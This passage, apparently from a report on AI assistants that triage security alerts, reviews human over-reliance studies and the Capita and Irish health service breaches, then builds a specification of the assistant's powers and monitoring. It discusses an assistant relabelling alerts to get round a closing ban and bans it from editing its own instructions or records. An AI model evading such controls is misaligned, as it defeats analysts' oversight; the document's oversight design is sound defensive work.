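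They treat the fall in precision, from 80% to 33%, as a sign that false alarms make analysts less accurate. Most or all of the fall is the base-rate effect again. Someone who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half the alarms are true, but 39% when only about one in seven is. The reported averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second group about 23%, so if anything the second group was slightly better at rejecting them.

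The extra time is a firmer result. The second group averaged 21 seconds per alarm, against 16. Perhaps false alarms take longer to rule out, or the participants saw too few true alarms to learn what they look like. The experiment lasted under an hour, so it can't show whether analysts stop looking after weeks of false alarms.

### Rare attacks

People also miss more attacks when attacks are rare, even if nobody has told them to distrust the system. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more steeply as attacks became rarer. Each person at that rate saw only three attacks, so the experiment measures the group's behaviour far better than any individual's.

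Annotators in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. Combining several people's answers usually reduced both errors, but it failed in one condition where targets made up 10% of cases. Individuals in that condition missed more than half of the targets, and a majority vote makes results worse when each voter is usually wrong. Adding a second reviewer is therefore not a reliable way to reduce the misses caused by rarity.

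The share of real threats in training can affect how well people judge later alarms. Layman and Roden describe an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people trained on a set with either 52% or 12% threats, then all judged a set of alarms that was 32% true. Those who had trained on the 52% set caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

Automation that removes most attacks leaves people worse at spotting the rest, a result Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". This describes a mail filter better than a triage assistant. The invented team's assistant mostly removes harmless alerts, which raises the share of attacks among the alerts analysts see from one in 200 to about one in nine. The danger is in the audit of dismissed alerts, where only one in about 3,800 is an attack. Reviewers who almost never find an attack will probably overlook some of the misses the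 audit is meant to catch. Adding staged attacks to the audited alerts would measure how often reviewers overlook attacks, and would make attacks less rare for them.

### Accepting a wrong verdict

Over-reliance is the opposite error, where an analyst accepts a wrong verdict from a system that is usually right. The best security experiment on it is Microsoft's test of its own product. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. A control group read emails in random order without AI. An "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with suspected attacks first. A "blind" group got the same order but didn't know an agent had chosen it.

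The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each analyst's queue of 25. The agent had supposedly judged one attack harmless and one harmless email malicious. Bono told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "harmless" verdicts about 95%.

| Email and agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
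| Attack, correctly judged malicious: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly judged harmless: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly judged malicious: analyst made the same error | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, wrongly judged harmless: analyst made the same error | 46% | 17% |

The control group never saw a verdict, so its column gives the rates for unaided analysts. Verdicts that wrongly called an email harmless raised the share of attacks missed by 29 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 12 to 46. Verdicts that wrongly called an email malicious had no significant effect. Bono concludes that analysts weren't accepting malicious verdicts without checking them. In support of this, the aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group. But each person saw only one planted error, so the data would also fit a 25-point increase in wrongly accepted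 malicious verdicts.

Deferring to verdicts of "harmless" also had a benefit. If 95 of every 100 such verdicts are right, the figures imply about 20 more correct decisions on harmless emails and 1.5 more missed attacks. That trade is worthwhile unless a missed attack does more harm than about 14 needless escalations. Many security teams would consider a missed attack much worse than that.

Bono recommends letting the agent close emails it judges harmless, as Microsoft's product does, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. Bono estimates that analysts would then find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute if the agent made no mistakes. About 83% of that gain comes from the shorter queue, and the rest comes from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

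The results for missed attacks are less reassuring. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team catches 70%, while the control group caught 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the loss at four points and reports no significant difference. But the trial tested whether the share caught would stay within three points of the manual result, and a four-point loss exceeds that margin. By the same figures, analysts who read every email with the agent's advice would catch about 81%, because they overturned 54% of the agent's incorrect "harmless" verdicts, but they would have five times as many emails to read.

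Asking people whether they trust an assistant is a poor substitute for such a test. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants followed a chatbot's incorrect advice in 16 of 30 security-policy tasks, even though some had said they distrusted it.

### Explanations, order and confidence

**Explanations** can help an analyst check a verdict or merely make the verdict more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in other fields showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four displays by having 12 analysts and 12 graduate students triage four alerts with each display.

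| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The difference in accuracy between the last two displays could be due to chance. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, included no unaided condition and doesn't report accuracy separately for wrong recommendations. The better displays may have helped people follow good advice without helping them reject bad advice.

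In *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations*, 18 professional analysts were more accurate when recommendations came with reasons than when they had limited recommendations or none. That comparison does not show how they would have treated a wrong recommendation.

Whether analysts see advice before or after forming their own view matters, because those who already have a view can compare it with the advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) warn in *ContextBuddy* that delaying advice can lead experienced analysts, who may already distrust AI, to ignore it. No security experiment described here compared the two orders directly.

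ContextBuddy picks out the information most relevant to an alert and shows evidence for and against each explanation, but it doesn't recommend a verdict. Thirteen people, nearly all without experience of intrusion detection, classified 65.4% of alerts correctly with all the information on screen and 86.5% with ContextBuddy's selection. They also took about 45 seconds less per alert with the selection. Accuracy returned to 65.4% when they could switch between the selection and the full set, but this condition always came last, so fatigue may have contributed. The gain shows the value of a good selection. The experiment didn't test whether leaving out a verdict helped, because no condition displayed one.

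**Advice presented with confidence** is more persuasive, whether or not it is right. Participants in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, were more likely to change their answers to match advice when it was presented with high confidence. In the phishing task run by Tariq and colleagues, the odds that people followed the model's answer were nearly five times as high when the answer was definite. The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, so clearer emails may have led to both definite answers and agreement. Across their two tasks, people corrected 28 of their own errors after advice, abandoned eight correct answers for wrong ones, and ignored correct advice 14 times. Making every answer more tentative would probably lead people to abandon fewer correct answers but ignore correct advice more often.

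### The risk of a quiet, reliable assistant

Fewer needless escalations should leave analysts less tired. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* describes a test in which the completeness of manual investigations fell by 29% as the work went on. Completeness held up better with AI support. The test counted investigative steps, so it can't show whether the verdicts stayed accurate.

But an assistant that is nearly always right gives people little reason to check it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Bono's analysts likewise deferred more to verdicts of "harmless", which they had been told were right 95% of the time, than to verdicts of "malicious", which they had been told were right 80% of the time. The trial always paired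 the higher figure with the "harmless" verdict, so the stated accuracy may not be the cause.

Keeping some needless escalations to hold analysts' attention would be a poor solution, since it uses up reviews and may bring back the first problem. Conklin and colleagues propose having people review a sample of automatically handled cases. They haven't tested this, but it adds checks without making the assistant worse.

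### From short tasks to a working shift

Short experiments are good at isolating causes, but the rates they measure may not carry over to a security centre. Random assignment in Bono's trial makes it likely that the wrong verdicts caused the extra misses. Participants in the Cry Wolf experiment spent about 20 seconds on an alarm with six fields, while tickets in the university centres described earlier took roughly 7 to 21 minutes. Attacks made up 14% or 50% of the experiment's alarms, compared with 0.5% of the invented team's alarms.

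Students also lack local knowledge. Layman and Roden cite an experiment in which knowing the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did. They argue that students may still resemble first-tier analysts, many of whom are novices. That is plausible for simple alerts, but experience could increase or decrease reliance on automated advice, because professionals can check more of it but have had more time to get used to a system. Gains for beginners may not transfer to experienced analysts. Ndichu and colleagues summarise a 2023 Microsoft trial in which 149 novices worked 26% faster and 7% more accurately with Security Copilot, and warn that the vendor ran it without blinding.

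None of these experiments followed the same analysts through months of shifts with a reliable assistant. A team has to measure that itself.

### Two measures for the pair

The **overturn rate** is the share of planted wrong verdicts that analysts reject. To measure it, the team attaches a "probably harmless" summary to some staged attack alerts, leaves similar ones without a summary, and compares how many attacks analysts recognise in each set. Bono's figures were 54% with the wrong verdict and 83% without advice. The figure without advice is essential because analysts may miss some attacks even when no summary misleads them.

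About 40 alerts in each set would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as Bono's, but detecting a 10-point gap takes about 265 in each. The team should spread the alerts over several weeks, because a burst of staged attacks makes attacks less rare and analysts more alert. It should also count how often analysts close staged attacks that the assistant correctly escalated with a warning. Otherwise, the team could raise the overturn rate just by teaching analysts to distrust everything.

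The **team miss rate** is the share of staged attacks that nobody recognises within a stated time, whether the assistant or an analyst dismissed the alert. The comparison without the assistant must give analysts the same number of hours. If the invented team's analysts read 100 of the 2,000 daily alerts at random and recognised 90% of the attacks among them, they would miss 95.5% of all attacks. Laboratory studies that give people time for every alert don't measure how much sorting helps when time is short. A fairer comparison than random reading is the team's old queue, sorted by severity, on randomly chosen days. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a similar design, which injects synthetic attacks and compares analysts' reports under two configurations of a security centre.

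The invented team already stages 100 attack alerts a month to test its assistant, and can also track what analysts decide about them. If the team's miss rate were 14.5%, it would exceed a limit of 22 misses by chance in fewer than one month in 50. If the rate rose to 25%, it would exceed the limit in about seven months in ten. Comparing the assistant's results with the analysts' decisions would then show whether to repair the assistant or the way analysts use it.

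## Incident reports and legal deadlines

Experiments can show how often people miss attacks, but not how much harm a missed attack does or how soon an escalation has to arrive. Official inquiries into real attacks give some evidence on both. In the two attacks described here, people left the alerts unanswered, and an assistant that dismissed the same alerts would have left the attackers just as free to act.

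### Capita: 58 hours to isolate one computer

Capita is a British outsourcing company whose work includes running pension schemes. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reconstructs an attack on Capita that began on 22 March 2023.

| Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes before | A malicious script reaches an employee's computer |
| 0 (08:00) | A detection tool raises a "high" alert, the second of four priority levels |
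| About 50 minutes | The security centre receives an automatic warning about a missed response target |
| 4 hours 21 minutes | The attacker logs in to another machine with a domain administrator's account, which has wide control over the network |
| 29 hours | The detection tool finds malware decrypting passwords saved on the first computer |
| 58 hours | The security centre isolates that computer |
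| About 7 days | The attacker starts copying data |
| Almost 9 days | The attacker releases ransomware |

The alert contained plenty of evidence. It included the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", identified the machine and referred to a written procedure. Nobody judged it harmless. The centre often had one analyst per shift, and in every month since November 2022 it had answered fewer than 30% of alerts at this priority within its one-hour target. Capita blamed an unusually heavy load, and high-priority alerts had doubled that March, but the centre had met its target even less often in December and January, when there were fewer alerts.

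Nobody closed the alert, so the mistake would not appear in a log of dismissals. The alert counts as a missed escalation only if the specification treats alerts left unread for a long time as dismissed.

The ICO concluded that, on the balance of probabilities, a response within one hour, or at least within four, would have confined the attack to one computer. The timeline supports this. The step that most needed to change was the 08:50 warning about the missed target, which went to the same overloaded centre. Warning someone outside the queue or isolating the computer automatically could have helped. Capita said its software stopped the script at once, but the script had already downloaded two attack tools, and a person still had to isolate the computer.

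By the time the centre acted, the attacker no longer needed the first computer. The written procedure required analysts to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO couldn't establish whether anyone had done so. Capita reconnected the computer four days later, after a clean virus scan. In a triage record, this would look like a real alert that had been resolved correctly. A late response therefore has to cover everything the attacker could have done during the delay.

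### The Irish health service: warnings that nobody connected

Attackers entered the network of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) on 18 March 2021 and released ransomware on 14 May, according to Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack*. The HSE's board commissioned PwC's review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), and several published summaries describe its findings.

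Ireland's health service had its first warning 44 days before the ransomware attack of May 2021. On 31 March, antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on the first infected workstation, according to BornCity's *Insides on Ireland's health service executive ransomware case in May 2021*. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for imitating attackers that real attackers also use, and Mimikatz steals passwords. On 7 May the antivirus software found Cobalt Strike on six servers, and staff again took no adequate action, according to the US health department's briefing *Lessons Learned HSE Attack*.

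The Stack reports that nobody escalated the antivirus alerts and that the HSE had no effective way to investigate alerts across its network. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* adds that the HSE lacked the expertise to understand them. Better sorting of alerts would not have fixed this, because whoever receives an escalation must be able to interpret it and have the authority to act.

Two other organisations caught up in the attack acted on what their tools detected and kept the ransomware off their systems, according to HHS. The Irish Times reports that the Department of Health contacted the national cyber security centre after a warning from its security provider, and protected most of its infrastructure. Two hospitals also noticed suspicious activity, but no central response followed. The missing step was combining warnings from separate bodies into one incident. Comparing these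 organisations is more informative than studying a single failure because they faced the same attackers, although they probably differed in staff and tools.

The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compared the HSE with published averages. The HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, against an average of 207, and 130 days to resolve it, against an average of 70. The detection time looks good only because the ransomware revealed the attack. Time to detection would therefore have been a misleading measure of the HSE's performance, since its staff never found the intrusion themselves.

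### Why case histories can't give a miss rate

Incident reports can't show how often a missed alert causes a disaster, because nobody writes one about an ignored alert that led to nothing. At Capita, for example, more than 70% of high-priority alerts missed the one-hour target in each of the five months up to the attack, but the ICO's case concerns only one of them.

Surveys have a similar weakness. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* reports that 92% of 1,150 security leaders had seen incidents they traced to missed or uninvestigated alerts. The survey, commissioned by the security company Illumio, counts organisations rather than alerts. An organisation with one such incident is counted the same way whether it misses 1% of attack alerts or half of them.

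### What a miss costs

Capita estimated that the attack would cost it up to £25 million before fines, according to Newswav's *Capita fined after millions of people's personal data stolen in cyber attack*. The fines added £14 million, bringing the total to as much as £39 million. That total includes some spending on better security, which Capita may have needed anyway. It excludes any compensation to the 3,973 people suing the company and the harm to the 6.7 million people whose data the attacker took.

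The expected cost of a missed alert is the chance that the attack goes on to do damage, multiplied by the damage that a prompt escalation would have prevented. If one in 200 missed alerts about infected laptops leads to a preventable loss of £39 million, the expected cost of each miss is £195,000, not the full £39 million. If the attacker already has an administrator's account and the chance is one in four, the expected cost is £9.75 million.

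The harm from missing an alert doesn't keep rising as an attack advances. Capita's attacker had already stolen the data by the time it released the ransomware. An alert at that point would have been very alarming and almost certainly real, but escalating it could have saved only what the attacker had not yet stolen or encrypted. Severity classes should therefore reflect the loss that a team can still prevent.

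The harm from a missed alert also depends on the asset and on other defences. An encoded command on a test machine with no stored passwords threatens little, while the same command on the accounts server threatens the payroll. The ICO found that Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into tiers, a step that would have made it harder for an attacker to get from an ordinary computer to the rest of the network. Capita's own tests had exposed this weakness by August 2022. If the accounts had been separated, the same missed alert would probably have done much less harm.

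The hypothetical team could use four classes. The costs are assumed and given as multiples of the cost of a needless escalation. The last column applies the cost threshold for a team with spare review capacity.

| Class | Example | Cost of a miss | Escalate if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unwanted program on an isolated test machine | 10 | 9% |
| Medium | Suspicious script on a laptop with an ordinary account | 200 | 0.5% |
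| High | Password theft, or an unexplained encoded command on the accounts server | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Critical | Unexplained use of an administrator's account | 10,000 | 0.01% |

An alert's class has to change as evidence arrives. Capita's alert kept its original priority even after the tools involved were known to be on the computer, and the ICO thought it should have been raised to the highest level. A practical rule is to reopen and reclassify earlier alerts, including dismissed ones, whenever a new alert involves the same machine or account. At Capita, the password theft on the second day would have triggered this rule six days before any data left the network.

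### How fast attackers move

Breakout time is the period between an attacker's first access and their move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, which is 65% faster than the year before and implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *Breakout time shrinks* (it-daily) reports another case in which the attacker began extracting data four minutes after first access.

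These figures come from attacks that CrowdStrike's analysts tracked, so they may not represent organisations that aren't its customers. The average also covers only intruders who reached a second machine, since the others have no breakout time.

In some attacks, one group breaks in and hands the access to another, which steals data or installs ransomware. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time to this hand-off. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The sample consists of organisations that called in Mandiant, so it probably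 leans towards serious attacks.

The 22-second figure is a reason to put some alerts in a higher class. A minor infection used to give defenders hours before a more dangerous group arrived, but now that group's tools may already be on the machine. The figure is of little use as a time limit, because no analyst can respond that quickly.

A missed time limit is no reason to drop an alert, because some attackers are slow and escalating after the first hour can still prevent most of the harm. Mandiant reports that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs at the affected companies. Capita's attacker waited about a week between gaining administrator access and copying data.

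### From attacker speed to a time limit

Detection, triage, review and isolation all have to fit within the average breakout time of 29 minutes. Capita's detection tool took eight minutes to raise its alert. The invented team's analysts complete 100 reviews a day, or one every 14 minutes, and isolating a machine might take one minute more. That leaves six minutes between the alert and an analyst opening it, and an assistant that investigates for three minutes uses half of that time.

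The team can't meet this limit for every escalation. At 89 escalations a day, the simple queue model gives an average of 2.2 hours from escalation to finished review. If analysts drop other work for the ten most serious alerts each day, those take 16 minutes on average. About a third of them would still take longer than the 17 minutes left after subtracting the time for detection, the assistant's work and isolation.

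For the fastest attacks, the assistant would have to isolate the machine before a person looks. Suppose an analyst will review the alert in either case. Let C_iso be the cost of isolating a harmless machine until the review ends, and D the extra damage a real attacker does in that time. Isolating first is cheaper when

p > C_iso / (C_iso + D).

If D is 100 times the cost of a review and mistakenly isolating a laptop costs 10 times as much as a review, the threshold for isolating it is about 9%. For a payroll server, where a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, the threshold is 50%. The 99% threshold from the earlier theory applied when waiting for a reviewer cost nothing. These lower thresholds apply only to isolation that an analyst can quickly undo.

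### What starts each legal clock

Incident reporting laws set deadlines in hours or days, but the deadlines run from different events. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, covers "essential" and "important" organisations. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms. In the US, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule covers public companies, and a law known as CIRCIA covers critical infrastructure.

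| Law | Event that starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 | In force |
| DORA | The firm classifies an incident as major | First report in 4 hours, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident | In force |
| SEC rule | The company determines that an incident is material | Public disclosure in four business days | In force |
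| CIRCIA | The organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | Report in 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| CIRCIA | The organisation pays a ransom | Report in 24 hours | Not yet in force |

Under NIS2, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), an incident is significant if it has caused, or is *capable* of causing, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. An incident in which an attacker gains an administrator's account may meet that test before the attacker takes anything. An alert that reaches the team's critical class should therefore prompt a legal check as well as a technical response.

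Under DORA, a firm must send its initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, according to Springlex's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025). The 24 hours start before anyone has decided that the incident is major, so a firm can't extend this deadline by classifying slowly. The next report is due within 72 hours of the first.

The SEC's deadline period starts later, when the company decides that the incident is material rather than when it discovers the incident, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. The company must make this decision without unreasonable delay, and an incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, according to the National Law Review. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to drop the disclosure requirement,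 but Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still listed it as in effect in September 2026.

CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a final rule. CISA sent that rule for White House review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

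None of these reporting periods starts when a detector raises an alert. If a team dismisses the alert and never learns of the attack, the period may never start. The ICO says Capita became aware of the ransomware attack on 31 March, nine days after the first alert. Capita notified the ICO that evening.

Capita was still liable for the nine days, because data protection law also requires appropriate security. The company objected that its one-hour target was an internal ambition that no regulation required. The ICO replied that internal measures were relevant. It also compared the target with those of 16 similar services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. A regulator may therefore treat a limit in a team's specification as evidence of what the team thought necessary. Leaving the limit out would offer little protection, since the ICO also relied on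 industry practice.

### From the 02:14 alert to the legal notice

Suppose the invented team works for a financial firm covered by DORA, and the encoded command on the accounts server comes from an attacker.

| Time | Event | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 02:06 | The attacker reaches the server | Breakout time starts |
| 02:10 | Payroll data begins to leave | No alert exists yet |
| 02:14 | The command raises an alert | A cautious team counts its 24 hours from here |
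| 02:17 | The assistant escalates the alert | |
| 02:19 | An analyst opens it | |
| 02:33 | The analyst finds no scheduled rollout and orders isolation | The firm is aware of an incident |
| 02:34 | The server is off the network | One minute before an average attacker would move on |
| 09:00 | Investigators discover the data theft | |
| 10:00 | Managers classify the incident as major | DORA's four hours start |
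| 14:00 | The first report is due | |

Counting the 24 hours from the alert avoids the legal question of whether an assistant's unread verdict already makes a firm "aware" of an attack. The team could instead count from 02:33, when a person recognised the attack, but lawyers would then have to settle that question. If investigation and classification may need 12 hours and the report four, eight hours remain for triage, including time in the queue, and the analyst in this example needed 19 minutes.

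Those 12 hours are enough to classify an incident but may not be enough to measure its extent. In January 2024, Capita put the number of people affected at about 4 million, then corrected this to 6.7 million that September. The first report has to go out with incomplete figures, and both EU laws provide for later updates.

Eight hours is a tighter limit than it seems, because in the simple queue model about 3% of escalations would exceed it at the team's present load. Together, the attackers' speed, the Capita case and the reporting laws suggest these limits:

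| Class | Time from alert to an analyst opening it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| High and critical | 6 minutes | Average breakout time, less detection, review and isolation |
| Medium | 1 hour | The response time that would probably have contained the Capita attack |
| Low | 8 hours | DORA's 24 hours, less investigation and reporting |

The one-hour limit is the most likely to be too long. Capita's attacker took more than four hours to gain administrator access, but an average criminal group in 2025 would have moved from the laptop to other systems half an hour before the limit expired. The team can accept one hour for medium alerts only if the assistant is allowed to isolate laptops first. When an alert passes its limit, it should go to a named person outside the queue, because another warning to the same analysts would repeat what happened at Capita at 08:50.

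## A worked specification with failure conditions

The invented team now has a cost and a time limit for each severity class, but it still judges its assistant by two overall limits, 100 escalations a day and 10 dismissals in 100 staged attack alerts. Neither limit distinguishes a missed alert about a test machine from one about an administrator's account. A full specification sets, for each class, the assistant's authority, the error the team will tolerate and the response when a limit is exceeded. The limits below follow from the team's invented numbers, so another team could reuse the method but would have to redo the arithmetic.

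### Classes and prohibitions

Suppose the 2,000 daily alerts divide as follows. The costs are multiples of the cost of a needless escalation.

| Class | Alerts per day | From attacks | Cost of a miss | May the assistant close them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 0.5 | 10,000 | Never |
| High | 190 | 2.5 | 1,000 | Yes, with evidence |
| Medium | 800 | 5 | 200 | Yes, with evidence |
| Low | 1,000 | 2 | 10 | Yes, with evidence |

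The assistant may also isolate a machine before an analyst looks, if it puts the chance of an attack above 9% for a laptop or 50% for a server.

A fixed rule sets each alert's class from the machine, the account and how far the attack seems to have got. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (NIST SP 800-61r3, 2025), the US standards institute's main guide to incident response, advises organisations to base triage and escalation on similar factors rather than order of arrival. The assistant may raise an alert's class but not lower it, so that it cannot get round the ban on closing critical alerts by relabelling them.

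Without that ban, the cost formula would let the assistant close four or five of the ten critical alerts a day, those with less than about a 0.013% chance of being attacks. But to confirm that such alerts are that safe, the team would have to review about 23,000 of them without finding an attack, which would take 14 years. A ban makes sense when a mistake would be ruinous and nobody can check whether its probability is low enough to justify the risk.

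It also has to be affordable. Banning closure of critical alerts costs fewer than five extra reviews a day, while extending the ban to high alerts would send all 190 to analysts who can read 100. Three other prohibitions cost little. The assistant may never:

- close an alert when a search has failed or a log source is missing;
- close an alert solely on the strength of text that an outsider could have written;
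- change detection rules, written exceptions, its own instructions or the record of past verdicts.

### Dividing the reviews

The team uses each of the three ways of stating the trade-off for a different purpose. It applies the cap on load first, because analysts can't do more than 100 reviews a day. It then uses the cost ratios to divide those reviews among the classes. It uses the miss limits to test whether the assistant performs as planned, not to set the thresholds.

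Audits of closed alerts take 11 reviews a day and staged attacks take about three, leaving 86 for escalations. With no penalty for reviews, the penalties set for each class would produce 95 escalations a day. Adding a penalty for each review, equal to 0.3 times the penalty for a needless escalation, reduces that to 84. The calculation assumes the two bell curves describe the assistant equally well in every class.

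| Class | Escalations per day | Miss rate | Attack alerts missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10.0 | 0% | 0 |
| High | 31.7 | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| Medium | 39.6 | 4.6% | 7 |
| Low | 3.0 | 32% | 19 |
| All | 84.3 | 9.0% | 27 |

The team is much better off even though the overall miss rate has risen from 5% to 9%. Low alerts account for nearly three-quarters of the misses. The expected harm from misses falls from 426 units a day to 74, and analysts get five fewer alerts. The specification sets no limit on the overall miss rate because an engineer could lower that rate by moving reviews from high alerts to low ones.

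### The failure conditions

An escalated alert that nobody opens within a day counts as a miss.

| Objective | Measure | Limit (illustrative) | Time window | Minimum sample | Data source | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical alerts reach a person | Critical alerts that the assistant closes or moves to a lower class | 0 | Continuous | Every critical alert | Decision log and 10 staged alerts a month | The assistant stops closing alerts in every class until engineers find the fault |
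| Few high misses | Staged high alerts missed | 4 | 90 days | 150 | Staged attacks | The assistant can't close high alerts of the types it missed |
| Few medium misses | Staged medium alerts missed | 9 | 90 days | 90 | Staged attacks | The same, for medium alerts |
| Low misses stay as planned | Staged low alerts missed | 15 | 90 days | 30 | Staged attacks | Engineers reset the threshold |
| Analysts can keep up | Escalations per day, including staged ones | 94 | 7-day average | 7 full days | Queue records | Engineers trace the rules behind the rise |
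| People see critical alerts quickly | Critical alerts unopened after 6 minutes | 10% | 30 days | 300 | Queue times | The manager adds on-call cover |
| Somebody or something stops other attacks in time | Staged alerts with no analyst and no isolation after 6 minutes (high) or 1 hour (medium) | 27 high, 18 medium | 90 days | 150 high, 90 medium | Staged attacks | The team reviews staffing and isolation thresholds |
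| Evidence before dismissal | Closures with no relevant record, or with a claim that no record supports | 0 | Continuous | Every closure | Investigation logs | The alert reopens; a person decides if a wider search finds nothing |
| Honest probabilities | Gap between the attacks that the assistant's scores predict among escalations and those analysts confirm | One-third | 30 days | 2,500 escalations | Analysts' verdicts | Engineers recalibrate; meanwhile analysts read a ranked list from the top |
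| Analysts correct wrong verdicts | Extra attacks that analysts close when a summary wrongly calls them harmless | 6 | 90 days | 40 with the summary, 40 without | Staged attacks | Analysts record their own view before they see the verdict |
| Stable behaviour over time | Change in the share of one rule's alerts that the assistant closes | 10 percentage points | Week on week | 200 alerts from the rule each week | Decision log | The team audits those closures; the assistant only recommends on that rule |
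| Service continues in an outage | Time without verdicts | 30 minutes | Each outage | One test alert every 5 minutes | Health checks | The last approved version takes over; if it fails, fixed rules sort the queue and nothing closes automatically |

### Where the limits come from

**Misses.** The team still stages 100 attack alerts a month but now divides them into 10 critical, 50 high, 30 medium and 10 low. An assistant that performs as planned should miss one or two of the 150 high alerts in a quarter. It would miss five or more by chance in about one quarter in 100, so the limit is four. If its true miss rate rose to 5%, it would exceed the limit in about 87% of quarters. The team responds on the day of the fifth miss rather than at the end of the quarter. It sets the limits for medium and low alerts the same way.

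**Load.** The limit of 94 keeps average turnaround to four hours. The expected load, including staged alerts, is 88, and the actual load would exceed 94 by chance in about one week in 30. Chance breaches are more frequent than for the miss limits, but a breach of the load limit leads only to an investigation.

**Time.** Analysts can't meet the time limits by reading alone. Even if they always took the most serious class first, in the simple queue model about 7% of critical alerts and a third of high ones would wait more than six minutes, and medium alerts would wait over two hours on average. The clock for high and medium alerts therefore also stops when the assistant isolates the machine. On the bell-curve assumption, the assistant would immediately isolate about two-thirds of the servers and four-fifths of the laptops in attacks of these classes. It would also needlessly isolate about five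 employees' laptops a day, so analysts should open those alerts early.

Medium alerts still unopened after an hour, and low ones after eight, go to the named person outside the queue.

Calibration can be checked without extra work, using the verdicts analysts already give on escalated alerts. The limit on calibration error is wide because analysts miss about a tenth of attacks and one intrusion can raise several alerts. This check doesn't cover the scores of closed alerts, which can be tested only through audits and staged attacks.

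**Wrong verdicts.** If the summary had no influence, analysts would close seven or more extra attacks in about one test in 100. If its effect were as large as the one in Bono's trial, the result would breach the limit in about 90 tests in 100.

If a rule produces 200 alerts a week and the assistant normally closes 95% of them, that share varies by about two points from week to week. A shift of ten points means something has changed, such as a log format, the company's software or an attacker's method.

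**Outage.** About 83 alerts arrive an hour, and analysts can review four an hour. A half-hour outage uses up half of the time allowed for medium alerts and leaves 42 alerts waiting. After the outage, the assistant would clear them in about 13 minutes at the speed Tsegai and colleagues measured for AIDA. Critical alerts don't wait for the assistant, because a fixed rule sends them straight to people.

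### Error budgets

Most of these limits allow some error. Site reliability engineering, the approach Google developed for running large online services, also plans for a fixed amount of failure. Engineers set a target, such as 99.9% uptime, and treat the remaining 0.1% as a budget, which comes to 43 minutes of downtime over 30 days. While some of the budget is left, they may release new features and accept the risk of faults. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing features and work on reliability.

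An error budget suits the load, time and outage conditions because the team sees every late alert and every minute of downtime, these failures are much alike, and the harm increases gradually as they add up.

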